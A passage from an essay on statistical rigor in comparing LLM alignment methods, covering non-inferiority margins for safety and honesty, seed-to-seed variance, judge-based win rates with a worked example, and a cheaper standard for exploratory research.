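Suppose the team sends 500 dangerous requests to each model, and each model complies with 25 of them, or 5%. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval extends 2.7 points in each direction, so N's model could comply with 7.7% of such requests when B's complies with 5%. If the non-inferiority margin is 1 point, the team has not shown that N is safe enough. It would need about 10,000 requests to have a 90% chance of showing this, even if the models were equally safe. Using the same requests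 for both models can reduce that number. A finding of "no significant difference" would not show that N is safe enough either, because a small test seldom detects a difference even when there is one.

One training run per method is not enough either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained a small Llama model repeatedly on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A team that trained only one model with each method could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the method, or miss a real effect of the same size.

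Requiring a method to pass on every measure makes the standard stricter. If a method is truly acceptable on five unrelated measures, and each test has a 90% chance of confirming this, the chance that all five tests do so is only 59%. This is a reason to plan larger tests rather than drop a measure the method failed.

Setting the margins is a value judgment. A team might accept a 2-point rise in needless refusals in exchange for better answers, but probably not a 2-point rise in deleted files. Small losses can also add up. If each of five successive methods scores 1 point lower on honesty than the one before it, all five could pass even though the final model scores 5 points lower than the original. Also comparing each new method with a fixed older model would reveal the cumulative loss.

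### Four claims and the evidence they need

The same experiment can support a weak claim and fail to support a stronger one. The table sets out four, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This judge prefers N's model to B's on these prompts | Counts of wins, ties and losses, with both response orders and a full description of the judge, prompts and settings |
| People prefer N's model to B's | Verdicts from a named group of people, or LLM verdicts corrected with a calibration set, on a sample large enough to pass the rule |
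| N produces models that people prefer to B's | The same result across several training runs of both methods, with equal tuning, the same data and fresh prompts |
| N aligns models better than B | All of this, plus every safety and honesty measure within its margin, and evidence that the wins come from better answers and not from style |

Even the last row shows only that N "aligns" models in the sense of making them more helpful without making them much less safe or honest on the measures tested. To claim that N makes models *more* honest, the team has to show an improvement in honesty, because staying within a non-inferiority margin only rules out a large decline. The abstract should therefore state which qualities improved and which the team only checked for decline.

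In the running example, the 240 wins, 60 ties and 200 losses show which method the judge preferred overall on these 500 prompts. It is doubtful that this preference extends even to similar prompts, because the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 49.9% to 58.1%, which includes 50%.

The results don't show that people prefer N's model. With the 200 human labels from the calibration example, the best corrected estimate was 49.8%, with an interval of 44% to 56%. The results also don't show that the method would produce a winner again, since the three training runs gave an interval of 46.5% to 61.5%. The claim about alignment is unsupported for the same reasons, and there is some evidence against it. In the example that split the prompts by kind, N's model won only 40% of comparisons on requests that call for caution.

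The team could write something less exciting than the planned abstract that readers could rely on: "On 500 prompts, an LLM judge preferred our model 240 times and the baseline 200 times, with 60 ties. We trained one model with each method."

The team would have a stronger result if, for example, it ran each method five times with equal tuning and N's models beat B's 58% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, on fresh prompts and after correction for judge error. The interval for the method would be 54.3% to 61.7%, provided that it also allowed for any error the runs share, such as uncertainty in the judge correction. Its lower end would be above 53%. If the safety and honesty measures also stayed within their margins, and the wins did not come from longer or better formatted answers, the team could say that N aligned this kind of model better than B in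 the respects it measured.

### A cheaper standard for exploratory work

Many researchers will object that this is too expensive. A small university group can't train ten models, tune both methods and pay human raters for every idea. If journals required all this, only large companies could publish new methods, and the field might lose good ideas along with bad ones.

The cost depends heavily on model size. Li trained about 240 models with up to 7 billion parameters for roughly $705. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours to compare three methods on one larger model. Small experiments are affordable, but their results may not hold for larger models, as Li's reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters shows. A group that can only afford small models can still meet the full standard if it limits its claim to small models.

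Teams can also use less compute for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings was already informative after 20–30% of training, so a team can stop runs with poor settings early and use the freed compute for repeated runs. Choosing settings on a very small model and reusing them on a larger one is riskier, because two LLM judges disagreed about which settings were better at 0.6 billion parameters, while their rankings agreed closely for the larger models.

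Most experiments only need to show whether an idea deserves another look. For that purpose, a cheaper standard is enough:

- one training run per method, with the same number of settings tried for each
- a direct comparison on a few hundred fresh prompts, with both response orders
- the counts of wins, ties and losses, and the number of variants the team tried
- a reading of at least 50 of the new model's losses, and a quick test for large declines in safety or honesty
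- a claim about this judge, these prompts and these two models, which the paper labels as exploratory

At this stage, following a false lead wastes an experiment. Meeting the full standard is worth the effort when other groups are likely to adopt the method, or when a company is about to use it on a model with millions of users.

Groups can share the cost of repeated training runs. If five groups each train both methods once under the same conditions, and publish the result whether or not N wins, readers will have five runs of each method, which none of the groups could afford alone.
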